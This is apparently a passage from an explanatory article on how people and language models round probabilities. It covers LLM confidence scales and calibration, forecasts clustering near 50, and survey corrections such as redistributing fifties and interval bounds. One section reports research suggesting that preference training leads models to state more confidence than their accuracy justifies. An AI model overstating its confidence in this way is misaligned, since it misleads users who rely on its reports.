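To adjust for question difficulty, Dai and Wang divided meta-d′ by d′ and called the ratio metacognitive efficiency. A ratio of 1 is meant to show that a model's stated confidence captures all the information it has about whether its answer is right. Averaged over the six main models and Llama-3-8B, the ratio was 0.70 on a 0–5 scale, 0.77 on 0–10, 0.82 on 0–20, 0.77 on 0–50 and 0.76 on 0–100. All seven models scored 0.03 to 0.08 higher on 0–20 than on 0–100, so Dai and Wang recommend the 0–20 scale.

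The models used more of the available values on the 0–20 scale. On MMLU, the spread of GPT-5.2's answers was equivalent to about three equally common values on the 0–100 scale and seven on the 0–20 scale. The benefit can't come from finer steps, because the 0–20 scale has 21 values, exactly as many as there are multiples of five from 0 to 100, and 19 out of 20 is as precise as 95 out of 100. It may be because 17 or 18 out of 20 has no habitual use comparable to "95 percent". Even so, 61 percent of GPT-5.2's answers on the 0–20 scale were multiples of five, which make up only five of the 21 values.

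The efficiency ratio compares meta-d′ with d′. In psychology, d′ normally measures how well someone performs the task itself, and meta-d′ measures how well their confidence tracks that performance. Dai and Wang's formulas calculate both from the confidence score, using different cutoffs, so a ratio of 0.92 does not mean that GPT-5.2 used 92 percent of what it knew.

The cut also affects the scales differently. With a cut at 0.9, only the top value counts as high confidence on the 0–5 and 0–10 scales, while both 19 and 20 count on the 0–20 scale. This may explain some of the coarser scales' apparent weakness. The comparison between 0–20 and 0–100 is fairer, because 19 and 20 correspond to 95 and 100.

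Some of the published figures contradict each other. Dai and Wang also report the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half (the AUROC). For Gemini 3.1 Pro they give an average of 0.79. But on TruthfulQA, Gemini said 100 for 698 of every 1,000 answers, and 75 percent of those were right. Since 700 of the 1,000 were right overall, about 75 percent of the right answers and 58 percent of the wrong ones were tied at 100. Even if Gemini had ranked all its other answers perfectly, the AUROC could be at most

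0.42 + ½ × 0.75 × 0.58 = 0.64.

The same calculation gives a maximum of 0.63 on GSM8K and 0.58 on MMLU, so the average can't be 0.79. At least one of the figures must be wrong. The counts of round numbers may be unaffected, but the evidence that confidence works better on a 0–20 scale needs an independent check.

The 0–20 scale's advantage in calibration also depends on how calibration is measured. Dai and Wang sorted the answers into ranges of confidence and averaged the gaps between confidence and accuracy. With ranges of equal width, GPT-5.2's average gap on MMLU fell from 8.2 points on the 0–100 scale to 5.4 on the 0–20 scale. With ranges that each held the same number of answers, it fell only from 5.1 to 4.8. For LLaMA-4-Maverick, the same change of ranges shrank the improvement from 3.3 points to 0.3.

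A further test on MMLU could have shown more clearly whether GPT-5.2 states its confidence from habit or judgment. The researchers reversed the labels, so that the bottom number meant certainty and the top number meant no confidence. A model that writes 95 out of habit would keep writing it. The efficiency ratio fell only from 0.94 to 0.91, which suggests that GPT-5.2 reversed its numbers too. But the ratio can't confirm this, because if the model had kept using the original scale, meta-d′ and d′ would both have turned negative and their ratio would have stayed positive.

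### Why the numbers are so high

Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2024) found in *Calibrating the Confidence of Large Language Models by Eliciting Fidelity* that chat models, including larger ones, kept to a few high levels of confidence. They suggest that overconfidence may result from training on human preferences, in which developers reward a model for responses that people like. If people like confident responses, a model could learn to express more confidence than its accuracy justifies.

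Another possibility is that stated confidence mainly reflects whether the model will stand by its answer. In *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, four models answered multiple-choice questions and rated their confidence. Later, each model saw its answer again and chose whether to give it to a user or say "I don't know." The confidence ratings usually predicted this choice better than they predicted whether the answer was right, by a median of 0.20 in AUROC. In most cases, a measure based on answer-token probabilities predicted both about equally well.

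On this account, a 95 means something like "I would give this answer", and a model that is willing to give most of its answers will state high numbers most of the time. In an extreme case, Gemma 4 31B stated 100 for more than 98 percent of its answers on MMLU-Pro, a hard test on which all four models got fewer than half of the questions right. This account does not explain why the numbers are round, so models could also have a habit of using round numbers.

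The comparison with token probabilities calls for some caution, because *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) shows that either stated confidence or token probability can perform better on the same answers, depending on how researchers measure them.

### Forecasts near the middle

Language models' forecasts of events can cluster near 50 percent. In *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities*, Schoenegger, Jones and colleagues (2025) asked four models from 2024, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 100 yes-or-no questions about events up to the end of that year. The median forecast and the most common one were both close to 50 percent. With the plainest prompt, the average forecast was only 13.4 points from 50.

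Forecasts cluster near 50 partly because of the questions asked. One question was whether the average temperature at a French weather station would be higher on December 15 than on December 8. About 50 is a sound estimate for someone without a weather report. Forecasts were closest to 50 on questions from two economic databases and Yahoo Finance, and many of these questions asked whether a figure would rise within a short period. Forecasts were further from 50 on questions from forecasting sites such as Metaculus and Polymarket.

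The researchers also tried 37 changes to the prompt. In one, they told the models to make sure that their predictions "do not unnecessarily favour round numbers". The Brier score rose by 0.011 (0.007 in a simpler analysis), so the forecasts got slightly worse. Tested on its own, the 0.011 rise would be statistically significant. But with 37 prompts, about two would pass that test by chance even if none had any effect, and the rise was not significant after correction for this.

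The instruction also raised the average forecast from 45.3 to 47.9 percent. If the models had only replaced 60 with 58 or 62, the changes should have roughly canceled out. The models seem to have changed their forecasts in some other way too, so the experiment is a poor test of whether rounding itself reduces accuracy. The experiment does suggest that simply telling a model to avoid round numbers won't improve its forecasts.

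These models are now old, and evidence on newer ones is less direct. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (2026) tested six models on prediction-market questions settled after the models' training ended. The best models barely beat a forecaster who always states the overall frequency of "yes". A model could get such a score by staying close to that frequency or by making bolder forecasts that are often wrong, so we can't tell from the score whether newer models still cluster near the middle.

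Language models can give probabilities that aren't multiples of five when a question is easy. In an example from Jhang, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol read about a man who spends his weekends watching birds, and put the chance that he both drives a long-haul truck and belongs to a birdwatching club at 2 percent.

### How models' heaps differ from people's

By one count, models round slightly less than people do. On the 0–100 scale, between 3.5 and 11.3 percent of answers from Dai and Wang's six main models were not multiples of five, compared with less than 2 percent of answers to either the stock market or the inheritance question in the Health and Retirement Study. People's answers can also be just as concentrated on a few values. On the inheritance question, about 80 percent of responses were 0, 50 or 100.

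But the human answers that clustered at round numbers came from thousands of people, each judging their own prospects, while a model's clustered answers all come from one model answering some 3,100 different questions. The closest human comparison is a person who gives the same number to question after question.

People's probabilities cluster at 50 or at the two ends of the scale, depending on the question, while models' confidence in their answers to test questions clusters between 90 and 100. Some of this difference comes from the task, because a model rates the answer it has already chosen as best. The six models were right on 68 to 81 percent of questions, so accurate confidence values would also lie mostly in the upper half of the scale. A fair comparison would require people's confidence in their own answers to the same questions.

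People also differ in how they round. *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (2025) cites research in which typical forecasters favored multiples of ten, while the most accurate, known as superforecasters, forecast to the single percentage point. The best scale may also differ between people and models. Dai and Wang cite research that found five to seven categories best for people, compared with 21 for their models. However, the human studies judged scales by other criteria, so the numbers are not directly comparable.

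A model that states 50 may be giving a real estimate rather than a blind guess. For example, on a four-option question, a model that has ruled out two options and can't decide between the others should say 50. In other settings, 50 can stand for "possible". Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026), in *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, asked 19 models to turn probability words into numbers. The models' average for "possible" was about 51, compared with about 37 in earlier studies of people. They gave "even chance" almost exactly 50 every time, but the prompt had already described 50 as a coin flip.

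Models sometimes output 50 percent because they lack information. When Petridis and colleagues asked for an explanation along with the number, the small model GPT-5.4-nano sometimes rated even "impossible" at 50 percent, "given no additional context". This resembles a human fifty-fifty answer because the number is unrelated to the word's meaning.

On test questions, however, a model that doesn't know the answer more often states a confidence near the top of the scale than a 50. According to Dai and Wang's figures, Gemini 3.1 Pro gave a confidence of 100 for roughly three fifths of its wrong answers, and moving or deleting its 50s would not change those errors.

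## Moving surplus fifties to other values

Redistribution moves surplus 50s to other values without removing any answers from the data. It suits surveys of people better than language models' confidence scores, which cluster near 100.

Bruine de Bruin and colleagues designed the method for existing survey data, when it is too late to ask people what they meant. Their two procedures both infer how many people would have said 50 if the survey had shown them a numeric scale, which discourages the phrase "fifty-fifty". They then subtract this number from the actual number of 50s and move the surplus to other values. *Apparent age and gender differences in survival optimism* (Comerford, 2021) describes the surplus as going to values that were unusually rare compared with a smooth distribution. For example, if 40 people said 30, 10 said 40 and 20 said 60, a smooth curve would put roughly 30 people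 at 40, so that value would receive some of the surplus.

The researchers validated both procedures on their own earlier data, then applied them to experts' judgments about groundwater pollution and bioremediation (the use of living organisms to break down pollutants). They evidently thought that experts, like the general public, could give surplus 50s. But the procedures are designed to reproduce the answers people would have given on a numeric scale, so even a perfect correction would share that scale's faults, such as empty answers of 10 or 20.

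### A worked example

Of the 1,000 researchers' estimates of extinction risk discussed earlier, 240 were 50 percent and the other 760 averaged 12 percent, which gives a face-value mean of 21.1 percent. If only 120 researchers would have said 50 on a numeric scale, the surplus is 240 − 120 = 120 answers.

A simple rule is to spread the surplus in proportion to the other answers. A value that accounts for 10 percent of the other 760 answers receives 10 percent of the surplus, or 12 answers. The 120 moved answers therefore also average 12 percent, and the new mean is

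(120 × 50 + 880 × 12) / 1,000 = 16.6 percent.

The effect on the median depends on how the other 760 answers are distributed. The table shows one distribution that averages 12 percent.

| Answer | As reported | After redistribution |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80 | 93 |
| 1 | 120 | 139 |
| 5 | 240 | 278 |
| 10 | 140 | 162 |
| 20 | 100 | 116 |
| 30 | 40 | 46 |
| 50 | 240 | 120 |
| 80 | 40 | 46 |

As reported, 440 people answered 5 percent or less and the next 140 answered 10, so the median is 10 percent. After redistribution, 510 answers are at 5 or less, and the median is 5 percent. This drop is partly luck, because when answers heap on a few popular values, the median either stays at one or jumps to another. If ten of the people who said 5 had said 10, the median would have stayed at 10 after redistribution.

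Spreading the surplus evenly from 0 to 100 leaves the mean at 21.1 percent, because the new numbers average 50, the value they replace. The median also stays at 10, since only about 7 of the 120 answers land at 5 or below. This method may seem more neutral because it doesn't assume that people with no idea lean toward low numbers, but it puts about 59 of the answers above 50, where only 40 of the other 760 researchers put theirs.

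In general, redistribution lowers the mean by

(surplus ÷ all answers) × (50 − average of the new values).

Under the proportional rule, the mean falls by 0.12 × (50 − 12) = 4.6 points. If the new values averaged 35, it would fall by 1.8 points, to 19.3 percent. A rule that fills gaps in a smooth curve could produce that average, because nobody in the table said 40, 60 or 70. Where the surplus fifties are moved can therefore matter as much as how many there are.

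Moving the surplus in equal numbers to the nearest values, such as 40 and 60, would not change the mean. *The econometrics of happiness* (2018) uses a similar rule for ratings of life satisfaction from 0 to 10, where people who struggle with the full scale concentrate their answers on a few values. If a respondent's predicted probability of answering 1 is lower than that of answering 0 and that of answering 2, the rule lowers the probability of 0 to match that of 1 and spreads the difference over neighboring values. The paper calls the experiment "somewhat ad hoc", but using neighboring values makes sense for people who simplified a real rating of 1 or 2. It makes less sense for fifty-fifty answers, because someone with no idea did not start from a number near 50.

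### What the analyst has to assume

The analyst has to get the expected number of 50s from outside the data or use a mixture model to estimate it from the shape of the whole distribution. In the example, every ten additional expected 50s raise the corrected mean by 0.38 percentage points. The corrected mean would be 14.3 percent with 60 expected 50s and 18.8 percent with 180.

The best source is an experiment in which a random part of the same sample answers on a numeric scale, but the type of scale matters. In the Dutch experiment by Bruine de Bruin and Carman, clicking on a line reduced answers of 0 and 100 as well as 50, so it probably also leads some people who sincerely mean 50 to click on a nearby number. Suppose that 120 of the 1,000 researchers sincerely mean 50, but 40 of them would click on 48 or 52. An analyst who counts only exact 50s on the line would expect 80 sincere 50s, treat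 160 as surplus and report a mean of 15.0 percent instead of 16.6. The analyst would move those 40 researchers' answers by an average of 38 points, when the researchers would have moved them by only two. Comparing the number of answers between 45 and 55 in the two formats would avoid this error.

The proportional rule, like dropping the fifties, assumes that people who don't know would otherwise have answered like everyone else. If the 120 would instead have averaged 30 percent, the correct mean is 18.7 percent.

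The calculation above treats 120 as the number of 50s that all 1,000 researchers would have given on a numeric scale, including those with no idea. An analyst might instead know that 120 researchers really believe 50. In that case, if the 120 researchers with no idea resemble the other 880, some of them would have arrived at 50 too, and the mean is 17.2 percent, the same as after dropping the surplus answers.

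### When many people really mean 50

Redistributing fifties can add error when many respondents sincerely believe the probability is near 50 percent. If all 240 researchers who said 50 had thought about the question and believed the chance was about even, the face-value mean of 21.1 percent would be right, and an analyst who expected only 120 fifties and moved the rest would introduce an error of 4.6 points. Comparing the answers with a smooth curve does not remove this risk. When asked about a fair coin, nearly everyone says 50 and hardly anyone says 40 or 60, so most of the correct answers would look like a surplus.

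A follow-up question in the 2008 Health and Retirement Study helps estimate how many people who answer 50 percent mean it as a probability. Interviewers asked for the chance that shares in a mutual fund would be worth more in a year, then asked people who said 50 whether they thought a rise and a fall were about equally likely or were just unsure about the chances. Gouret (2015) reports in *What can we learn from the fifties?* that 2,124 of the 3,399 people who said 50 (62.5 percent) were unsure. The other 1,275 made up 8.1 percent of all 15,727 respondents.

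An analyst should not borrow the expected number of sincere 50s from a different question. On the same survey's inheritance question, only 4.3 percent of responses were 50. An analyst who expected that share on the mutual fund question would allow for 676 sincere 50s, and would move to other values about 600 answers from people who had said they meant 50.

The split was similar for questions about survival. According to research that Comerford cites, 63 percent of people who gave themselves a 50 percent chance of living to 75 then said they did not think they were equally likely to reach that age or not. On either subject, deleting every 50 would discard many answers from people who did mean 50 percent.

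Given these uncertainties, it makes sense to report results with and without the correction. *Evaluating distributional regression strategies for modelling self-reported sexual age-mixing* (2021) did this with data on the ages of people's sexual partners. One survey had asked how many years older or younger a partner was, and too many women aged 24 appeared to have partners aged exactly 29. The researchers smoothed out these heaps and analyzed the adjusted data alongside the original. If the two data sets had led to different conclusions, the researchers would have had to consider heaping as a possible cause.

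### Corrected totals, unidentified people

Redistribution corrects the distribution of answers but can't identify which people answered 50 because they had no idea. In the example, an analyst knows that 120 of the 240 fifties are surplus. If she picks 120 at random and gives those people new values, about 60 will be people who meant 50. The new values will also be unrelated to those people's other answers, so any correlation between the two will weaken.

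For the same reason, the method can't improve predictions about individuals. When people forecast their own survival, each respondent is predicting a different event. Comerford says that moving 50s in these forecasts may give a better picture of how optimistic a population is, but does not help predict who will die.

### Finding uninformative answers by contradiction

Gouret found a way to identify some uninformative answers individually, without assuming they are all 50s. The data come from interviews between July 1999 and March 2001 for the Survey of Economic Expectations, a telephone survey of Americans. Respondents imagined investing $1,000 in a stock fund and named the lowest and highest amounts the investment could be worth in a year. They then gave the percent chance that it would be worth more than each of four amounts, which the interviewer's computer chose using the midpoint of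 the respondent's range.

Suppose a woman says that the lowest possible value of an investment is $1,050 and the highest is $1,200. The first amount she is asked about is $1,000. Her answer should be close to 100, and an answer of 50 would contradict her earlier statement that the investment can't fall that far.

People may use "lowest possible" loosely, so Gouret allows up to a 10 percent chance that the investment ends at or below the stated minimum. The woman's answer should then be between 90 and 100. A 50 is 40 points too low, and Gouret classifies it and any lower answer as uninformative. The reverse applies when the first amount is above the stated maximum. When the amount is between the minimum and the maximum, almost any answer could be sincere, so Gouret draws no conclusion.

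The table combines the three rounds of interviews, in which 1,231 people answered all the necessary questions.

| | First amount outside the stated range | First amount inside the stated range |
|---|---|---|
| All answers | 878 | 353 |
| Answers of 50 | 150 | 86 |
| Other uninformative answers | 90 | Unknown |

At least 150 of the 236 fifties, or 64 percent, were therefore uninformative. The journal version of *What can we learn from the fifties?* (Gouret 2017) puts the minimum at 65 percent. The remaining third were not necessarily sincere, because under Gouret's rule a 50 can count as uninformative or unknown but never as informative.

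The table can be used to estimate roughly how many of the unknown fifties were uninformative. When the first amount was outside the stated range, 17 percent of people said 50 although it made no sense, compared with 24 percent who said 50 when the amount was inside the range. If uninformative fifties were equally common in both groups, they made up about 60 of the 86 unknown fifties, which brings the total to 210 of 236, or 89 percent. That may be too high, because everyone in the smaller group had named a minimum below $1,000, so they had at least considered a loss and may have thought harder about the question.

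Even Gouret's lower figure depends on how people understood the first questions. Someone might name $1,000 as the lowest value because they think the fund could easily end the year where it started. A 50 percent chance of exceeding $1,000 would then be a reasonable answer, but Gouret would count it as uninformative. Gouret gets the same classification when allowing a 20 percent chance at or below the minimum, but only by also lowering the threshold for an uninformative answer from a 40-point miss to a 30-point miss. If the threshold had stayed at 40 points, no answer of 50 percent would have counted as uninformative.

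Gouret found that 90 of the 240 uninformative answers were not 50s. Most were other multiples of five. An analyst who moves only the surplus 50s leaves these answers in place, and the proportional rule even adds to them, because it spreads the surplus 50s in proportion to all the other answers, including the uninformative ones. The problem was smaller among the 979 people whose four answers were complete and usable enough to estimate a full distribution of returns, because 50s made up 74 percent of that group's uninformative answers.

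Gouret also tested whether the uninformative answers distort later analysis by fitting a normal curve to each person's four probabilities. The curve's center is the person's expected return, and its width is their perceived risk. In the 1999 interviews, leaving out the unknown cases, differences in perceived risk explained 11 percent of the variation in expected returns. This rose to 43 percent without the uninformative 50s and to above 60 percent without any uninformative answers.

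Part of that improvement is built into the calculation. When the first amount is $1,000, a normal curve that fits the answer Q exactly has

expected return = z(Q) × risk,

where z converts a probability into standard deviations, as in the formula for meta-d′. Since z(50%) is 0, anyone who says 50 gets an expected return of zero, whatever their perceived risk. Someone who says 90 gets an expected return of 1.28 times the risk. Removing the 50s would therefore strengthen the link between risk and return even if every one of them were sincere. The contradictions themselves are better evidence that the answers were empty.

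Gouret recommends that surveys always set the first amount below the respondent's stated minimum, so that everyone's answer can be checked. This works for quantities such as investment values or incomes, but a yes-or-no event, such as human extinction, has no minimum and maximum to compare with the stated probability. For such events, Gouret suggests asking for a range of probabilities instead of a single number.

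## Replacing each answer by an interval

Redistribution treats all answers of 50 alike, but the interval reading can assign different ranges of possible beliefs to two people who both say 50, because Manski and Molinari estimate how coarsely each person rounds.

### Inferring how a person rounds

Manski and Molinari developed their rule with 38 questions from the Health and Retirement Study's 2006 interviews. The rule assigns each person a rounding type based on the most precise answer they gave. A man who answers 0, 20, 50 and 100 is classed as rounding to the nearest ten, because of his 20. If he had also answered 35, he would be classed as rounding to the nearest five. The rule then replaces each of his answers with an interval that extends half a rounding step to either side and stops at 0 and 100.

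Yudan Ying (2017) repeated the analysis in a thesis also titled *Rounding Probabilistic Expectations in Surveys*, which quotes the full rule. The rule gives the following ranges for answers of 0, 50, 70 and 100.

| Answers the person uses | 0 | 50 | 70 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only 0 and 100 | 0–50 | – | – | 50–100 |
| Only 0, 50 and 100 | 0–25 | 25–75 | – | 75–100 |
| Multiples of ten | 0–5 | 45–55 | 65–75 | 95–100 |
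| Multiples of five | 0–2.5 | 47.5–52.5 | 67.5–72.5 | 97.5–100 |
| Also some from 1 to 4 or 96 to 99 | 0 | 47.5–52.5 | 67.5–72.5 | 100 |
| Also others, such as 37 | 0 | 50 | 70 | 100 |

A missing answer becomes 0–100. The interval and face-value readings are the same in the last row because the rule treats every answer from anyone who says 37 as exact.

The width of the ranges depends heavily on how many questions the analyst uses to determine a person's type. Ying calculated ranges for 6,713 people's chance of living to 75. When the analysis used only the health questions to determine the type, 47 percent of the ranges were at most 5 points wide. With all 38 questions, 77 percent were that narrow. In repeated random draws of 12 questions, only 25 percent of people had ranges averaging 5 points or less.

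The respondents' beliefs were the same in every version. Adding questions can only narrow the ranges, because a single precise answer can move someone to a finer type and no answer can move them to a coarser one. Some of the narrowing reflects better knowledge of how people round, and some comes from stray answers.

### Separate types for the tails and the center

Giustinelli and colleagues revised the rule in a 2018 working paper, the source of the earlier counts of round answers, and published the final version in 2022. They pooled the interviews from 2002 to 2014, with an average of 107 answers per person. Their version gives each person a separate type for each of three subjects (personal health, personal finances and the general economy). Within each subject, it also separates the tails of the scale (0 to 24 and 76 to 100) from the center (25 to 75). It classifies people who use only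 25, 50 and 75 in the center as rounding to the nearest 25, while the old rule would have classified them as rounding to the nearest five.

The new rule also requires more evidence before it assigns someone a fine type. To count as rounding to the nearest five in the center on health questions, a person must give two center answers at least that precise about health, or one about health and another on a different subject. Giustinelli and colleagues chose this stricter test because a type that is too fine gives a range that may exclude the person's belief, while a type that is too coarse gives a range that is wider than necessary but still contains it.

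Suppose a man who usually rounds to tens gives some other multiple of five in 3 percent of his answers, for no particular reason. After 12 answers, the chance that he has done so at least once is 31 percent, and the chance that he has done so at least twice is 5 percent. After 107 answers, the chances are 96 and 83 percent. Requiring two answers therefore helps a great deal in a short survey but only a little in a long one. (This ignores the division by subject and part of the scale, which makes the new rule somewhat stricter.)

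The working paper's main example is a person who answers 5, 30, 60 and 85 to four questions about personal finances. The answers in the tails, 5 and 85, are multiples of five but not of ten, so this person rounds to the nearest five there. The answers in the center, 30 and 60, are multiples of ten, so the rounding there is to the nearest ten.

| Answer | 2010 rule | 2018 rule |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.5–7.5 | 2.5–7.5 |
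| 30 | 27.5–32.5 | 25–35 |
| 60 | 57.5–62.5 | 55–65 |
| 85 | 82.5–87.5 | 82.5–87.5 |

The 2010 rule gives narrower ranges in the center because it applies the precision of the 5 and the 85 to the whole scale.

One or two more answers can change the result in odd ways. If the same person also said 2, and gave no such precise answer on other subjects, they would still be classified as rounding to the nearest five. The 2 would become 0–4.5, even though nobody who always rounds to the nearest five would say 2. If the person also said 98, every tail answer about finances would count as exact, and the range for the 5 would shrink from 2.5–7.5 to a single point.

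The share of respondents who rounded more finely in the tails than in the center was 45 percent for health, 61 percent for personal finances and 40 percent for the general economy. Only 3 to 7 percent did the opposite. The rule may exaggerate this difference, because a precise answer on another subject counts toward the tail type wherever it is on the scale, but toward the center type only if it is in the center. The figure for finances may also be higher partly because respondents gave more answers on that subject, an average of 66 each, compared with 19 on health and 22 on the economy.

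Counts that don't depend on the rule show the same pattern. The tails and the center each contain 40 whole numbers that aren't multiples of five. On the question about living to 75, 1.3 percent of responses were such numbers in the tails and 0.1 percent were such numbers in the center, although the two parts received similar shares of all responses (53 and 43 percent). An analyst who applies one type to the whole scale will therefore tend to make the ranges around 50 too narrow.

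### Bounds on a mean, a median and a share

Once every answer is a range, the analyst can calculate the lowest and highest results the ranges allow. Suppose nine people state their chance of living to 75.

| Answer | Rounds to nearest | Range |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 10 | 15–25 |
| 30 | 10 | 25–35 |
| 50 | 50 | 25–75 |
| 50 | 10 | 45–55 |
| 50 | 5 | 47.5–52.5 |
| 60 | 10 | 55–65 |
| 75 | 5 | 72.5–77.5 |
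| 80 | 10 | 75–85 |
| 100 | 50 | 75–100 |

The mean is lowest if everyone's belief is at the bottom of their range and highest if everyone's is at the top:

lowest mean = 435 / 9 = 48.3 percent

highest mean = 570 / 9 = 63.3 percent.

These bounds are 15 points apart, which is the average width of the nine ranges. The face-value mean is 57.2 percent, above the midpoint of the bounds (55.8) because the person who said 100 can only have rounded up. When many people answer 0 or 100, the face-value mean can be far from the midpoint.

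To bound the median, the analyst sorts the nine lower ends and takes the fifth, then does the same with the upper ends. The median belief is therefore between 47.5 and 65 percent, while the median of the answers taken at face value is 50 percent.

To find the share of people whose chance is above some threshold, the analyst counts the ranges entirely above it to get the minimum, then adds the ranges that contain it to get the maximum. Four of the nine people certainly have a chance above 50 percent and another three may, so the share is between 44 and 78 percent. With a threshold of 70 percent, three or four people have a chance above it, or 33 to 44 percent.

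The bounds for the threshold of 50 are so wide because a third of the group answered exactly 50. *Coarsening-adjusted estimators for finite-population indicators* (2026) points out that rounding may hardly affect a mean but strongly affect a median or a share above a threshold, if answers heap at the threshold. Analysts who can choose their thresholds should therefore put them between popular answers, at 45 or 55 rather than 50.

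Surveying more people shrinks an ordinary margin of error, but it doesn't bring these bounds closer together. If 9,000 people gave answers in the same proportions, the bounds on the mean would still be 48.3 and 63.3 percent. Economists call this kind of analysis partial identification, and *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification* (2020) treats rounded probabilities as one of many cases in which researchers know only the interval that contains each value.

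The 2018 working paper reports how wide the ranges were for three questions in the 2014 interviews. The last column gives the average width, which equals the distance between the bounds on the mean.

| Question | 5 points or less | Over 5, up to 10 | Over 10, under 100 | 100 points | Average width |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Living to 75 | 38.7% | 44.0% | 14.3% | 3.0% | 14.1 |
| Working full time after 62 | 61.9% | 34.0% | 3.5% | 0.6% | 6.9 |
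| Mutual funds rising within a year | 31.9% | 49.7% | 8.7% | 9.7% | 18.8 |

On every question, more than four in five ranges were at most 10 points wide, so a few very wide ranges account for much of the average width. The average on the mutual fund question was 18.8 points, and about half of that comes from the 9.7 percent of people who gave no number and whose ranges are therefore 0–100. Excluding them lowers the average to 10.1 points but requires the same assumption as dropping the fifties.

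### Why regression bounds become so wide

Researchers usually want to know how beliefs differ between groups, but the bounds on those differences can be too wide to be useful. A regression estimates how an outcome changes with one characteristic while holding others constant. Ying repeated Manski and Molinari's regression of the chance of living to 75 on sex and age. The table shows the results in percentage points.

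| Reading of the answers | Men compared with women | Each extra year of age |
|---|---|---|
| Face value | −5.4 | +0.25 |
| Ranges, types from health questions | −19.6 to +10.1 | −0.97 to +1.37 |
| Ranges, types from all questions | −14.6 to +4.5 | −0.54 to +0.98 |
| As above, without missing answers | −11.3 to +0.5 | −0.22 to +0.68 |
| As above, also without people who used only 0, 50 and 100 | −10.8 to −0.4 | −0.19 to +0.61 |

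At face value, men gave themselves a chance 5.4 points lower than women of the same age. With ranges, an analyst can tell which sex is more optimistic only after removing the people who gave no number and those who rounded most coarsely. Sampling error adds uncertainty. The 95 percent confidence interval for the last row runs from −12.0 to +0.8, which includes zero, while the one for the face-value estimate runs from −6.9 to −3.9.

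The bounds are wide because they allow for the worst case in both groups at once. If age is left aside, they are

lowest difference = mean of men's lower ends − mean of women's upper ends

highest difference = mean of men's upper ends − mean of women's lower ends.

The distance between the bounds is the average interval width for men plus the average interval width for women. With types from all questions, the average width was 9.7 points, so the bounds should be about 19.4 points apart, and they were 19.1 apart. The bounds are roughly the face-value difference plus or minus the average width. Even if everyone rounded to the nearest five, the bounds would run from about −10.4 to −0.4, which barely excludes zero.

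The true difference would be near either bound only if nearly all men rounded in one direction and nearly all women in the other, which is unlikely if people round for convenience. The bounds include such cases because the method assumes nothing about where in the range a belief lies. A mixture model can produce a single estimate because it makes stronger assumptions about how people arrive at their answers.

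Wide bounds are no reason to trust the face-value estimate. Giustinelli and colleagues illustrate this with two people who round to the nearest 25 and whose working hours depend on how long they expect to live. If their beliefs are 40 and 60 percent, both say 50, and an analyst will look for another reason why one works much more. If their beliefs are 37 and 38 percent, one says 25 and the other 50, and life expectancy will seem to have almost no effect on work. With ranges of 12.5–37.5 and 37.5–62.5, the analyst can at least see that the second pair may have nearly the same belief.

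Ranges also make hypotheses harder to reject. *Rationalizing Rational Expectations* (2020) tests whether people's stated expectations are compatible with rational forecasts of what later happens to them. If people round to the nearest five, an answer of 5 percent could mean anything from 2.5 to 7.5 percent, so more sets of answers pass the test, and passing is weaker evidence that people forecast rationally.

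### When the belief lies outside the range

The method assumes that the range contains the person's belief, though not where in the range the belief lies. This requires people to round in much the same way from question to question. Suppose a woman knows that her chance of losing her job is 3 percent but has only a rough idea of whether she will leave an inheritance. If she gives two answers as precise as 3, the 2018 rule treats all her tail answers about finances as exact.

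Rules that classify respondents by their most precise answers work especially badly for language models, which can give thousands of answers. GPT-5.2 gave a confidence that wasn't a multiple of five in about 6 percent of more than 3,000 answers. The 2010 rule would classify it as exact near the top of the scale, and the 2018 rule almost certainly would too. Its most common answer, 95, would then have a range of zero width, although it gave that answer about two fifths of the time and was plainly not reporting to the nearest point each time. An analyst could instead classify by the most common level of precision, but would then have to decide how many exceptions to allow.

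Fifty-fifty answers are a more serious problem for surveys of people. Suppose a man answers 10, 30 and 70 to questions he understands, then says 50 about the stock market because he has no idea. The rule turns his 50 into 45–55, which looks more cautious than taking the 50 at face value but still treats "no idea" as a fairly precise belief.

In Gouret's investment questions, 236 people said 50, and 150 of them had named limits that implied a chance of at most 10 or at least 90 percent. The 2010 rule gives a 50 a range no wider than 25–75, so if these people meant the limits they named, the rule would miss all 150 beliefs, whatever the person's rounding type.

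Gouret could detect these cases because the questions are nested, meaning they concern different amounts of the same quantity. *On Probabilistic Expectations and Rounding in Surveys* (Gouret, 2016) used the format of three questions from the same survey to measure how coarsely people round. On each question, most answers of 50 and many other multiples of ten were rounded so coarsely that only a wide range would have been meaningful. Younger people were more likely to round this coarsely when asked about the Social Security benefits they would collect at 70, perhaps because those benefits were further away.

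An analyst can allow for answers of 50 that mean "unsure" by replacing them with the range 0–100, but this makes the bounds on the mean much wider. In 2014, 27.3 percent of people answered 50 to the mutual fund question. If 62.5 percent of them were unsure, as in the 2008 follow-up, about 17 percent of all respondents would need the full range. The bounds on the mean would then be about 34 points apart instead of 18.8. That is too wide for most purposes, but narrowing the bounds would require an assumption about what unsure respondents believe.

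Researchers also can't use the full interval reading on short surveys, because it needs many answers from each person. Giustinelli and colleagues suggest that researchers with few questions might draw on what is known about similar respondents. In the Health and Retirement Study, people with more education and higher cognitive scores rounded less, and people over 80 rounded more than people in their fifties. But these patterns give only the odds that a person rounds in a certain way. One graduate may round to the nearest five while another of the same age rounds to the nearest 50.

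### Asking for the range directly

Both the 2010 and 2018 papers end by recommending that surveys collect more information so that analysts have less to infer. Manski and Molinari proposed asking people how much they rounded and why. Giustinelli and colleagues proposed letting respondents give either a single number or a range. Someone who thinks the probability is exactly 50 percent can then answer "50", someone with a rough idea can answer "40 to 70", and someone with no idea can answer "0 to 100".

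The analyst can use these ranges in the same calculations as the inferred ones. If three people answer 50, 40 to 70 and 0 to 100, their mean belief is between 30 and 73.3 percent. Anyone who considers the last answer uninformative can also report the range without it, 45 to 60 percent, so readers can see how much the result depends on including it. A survey that recorded 50 for all three would show a mean of 50 and no sign of disagreement or doubt.

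The same three economists' dementia survey suggests that stated ranges would often differ from inferred ones. The typical stated range was 20 points wide, while the most common width of the inferred ranges in the 2014 interviews was 10 points on all three questions.

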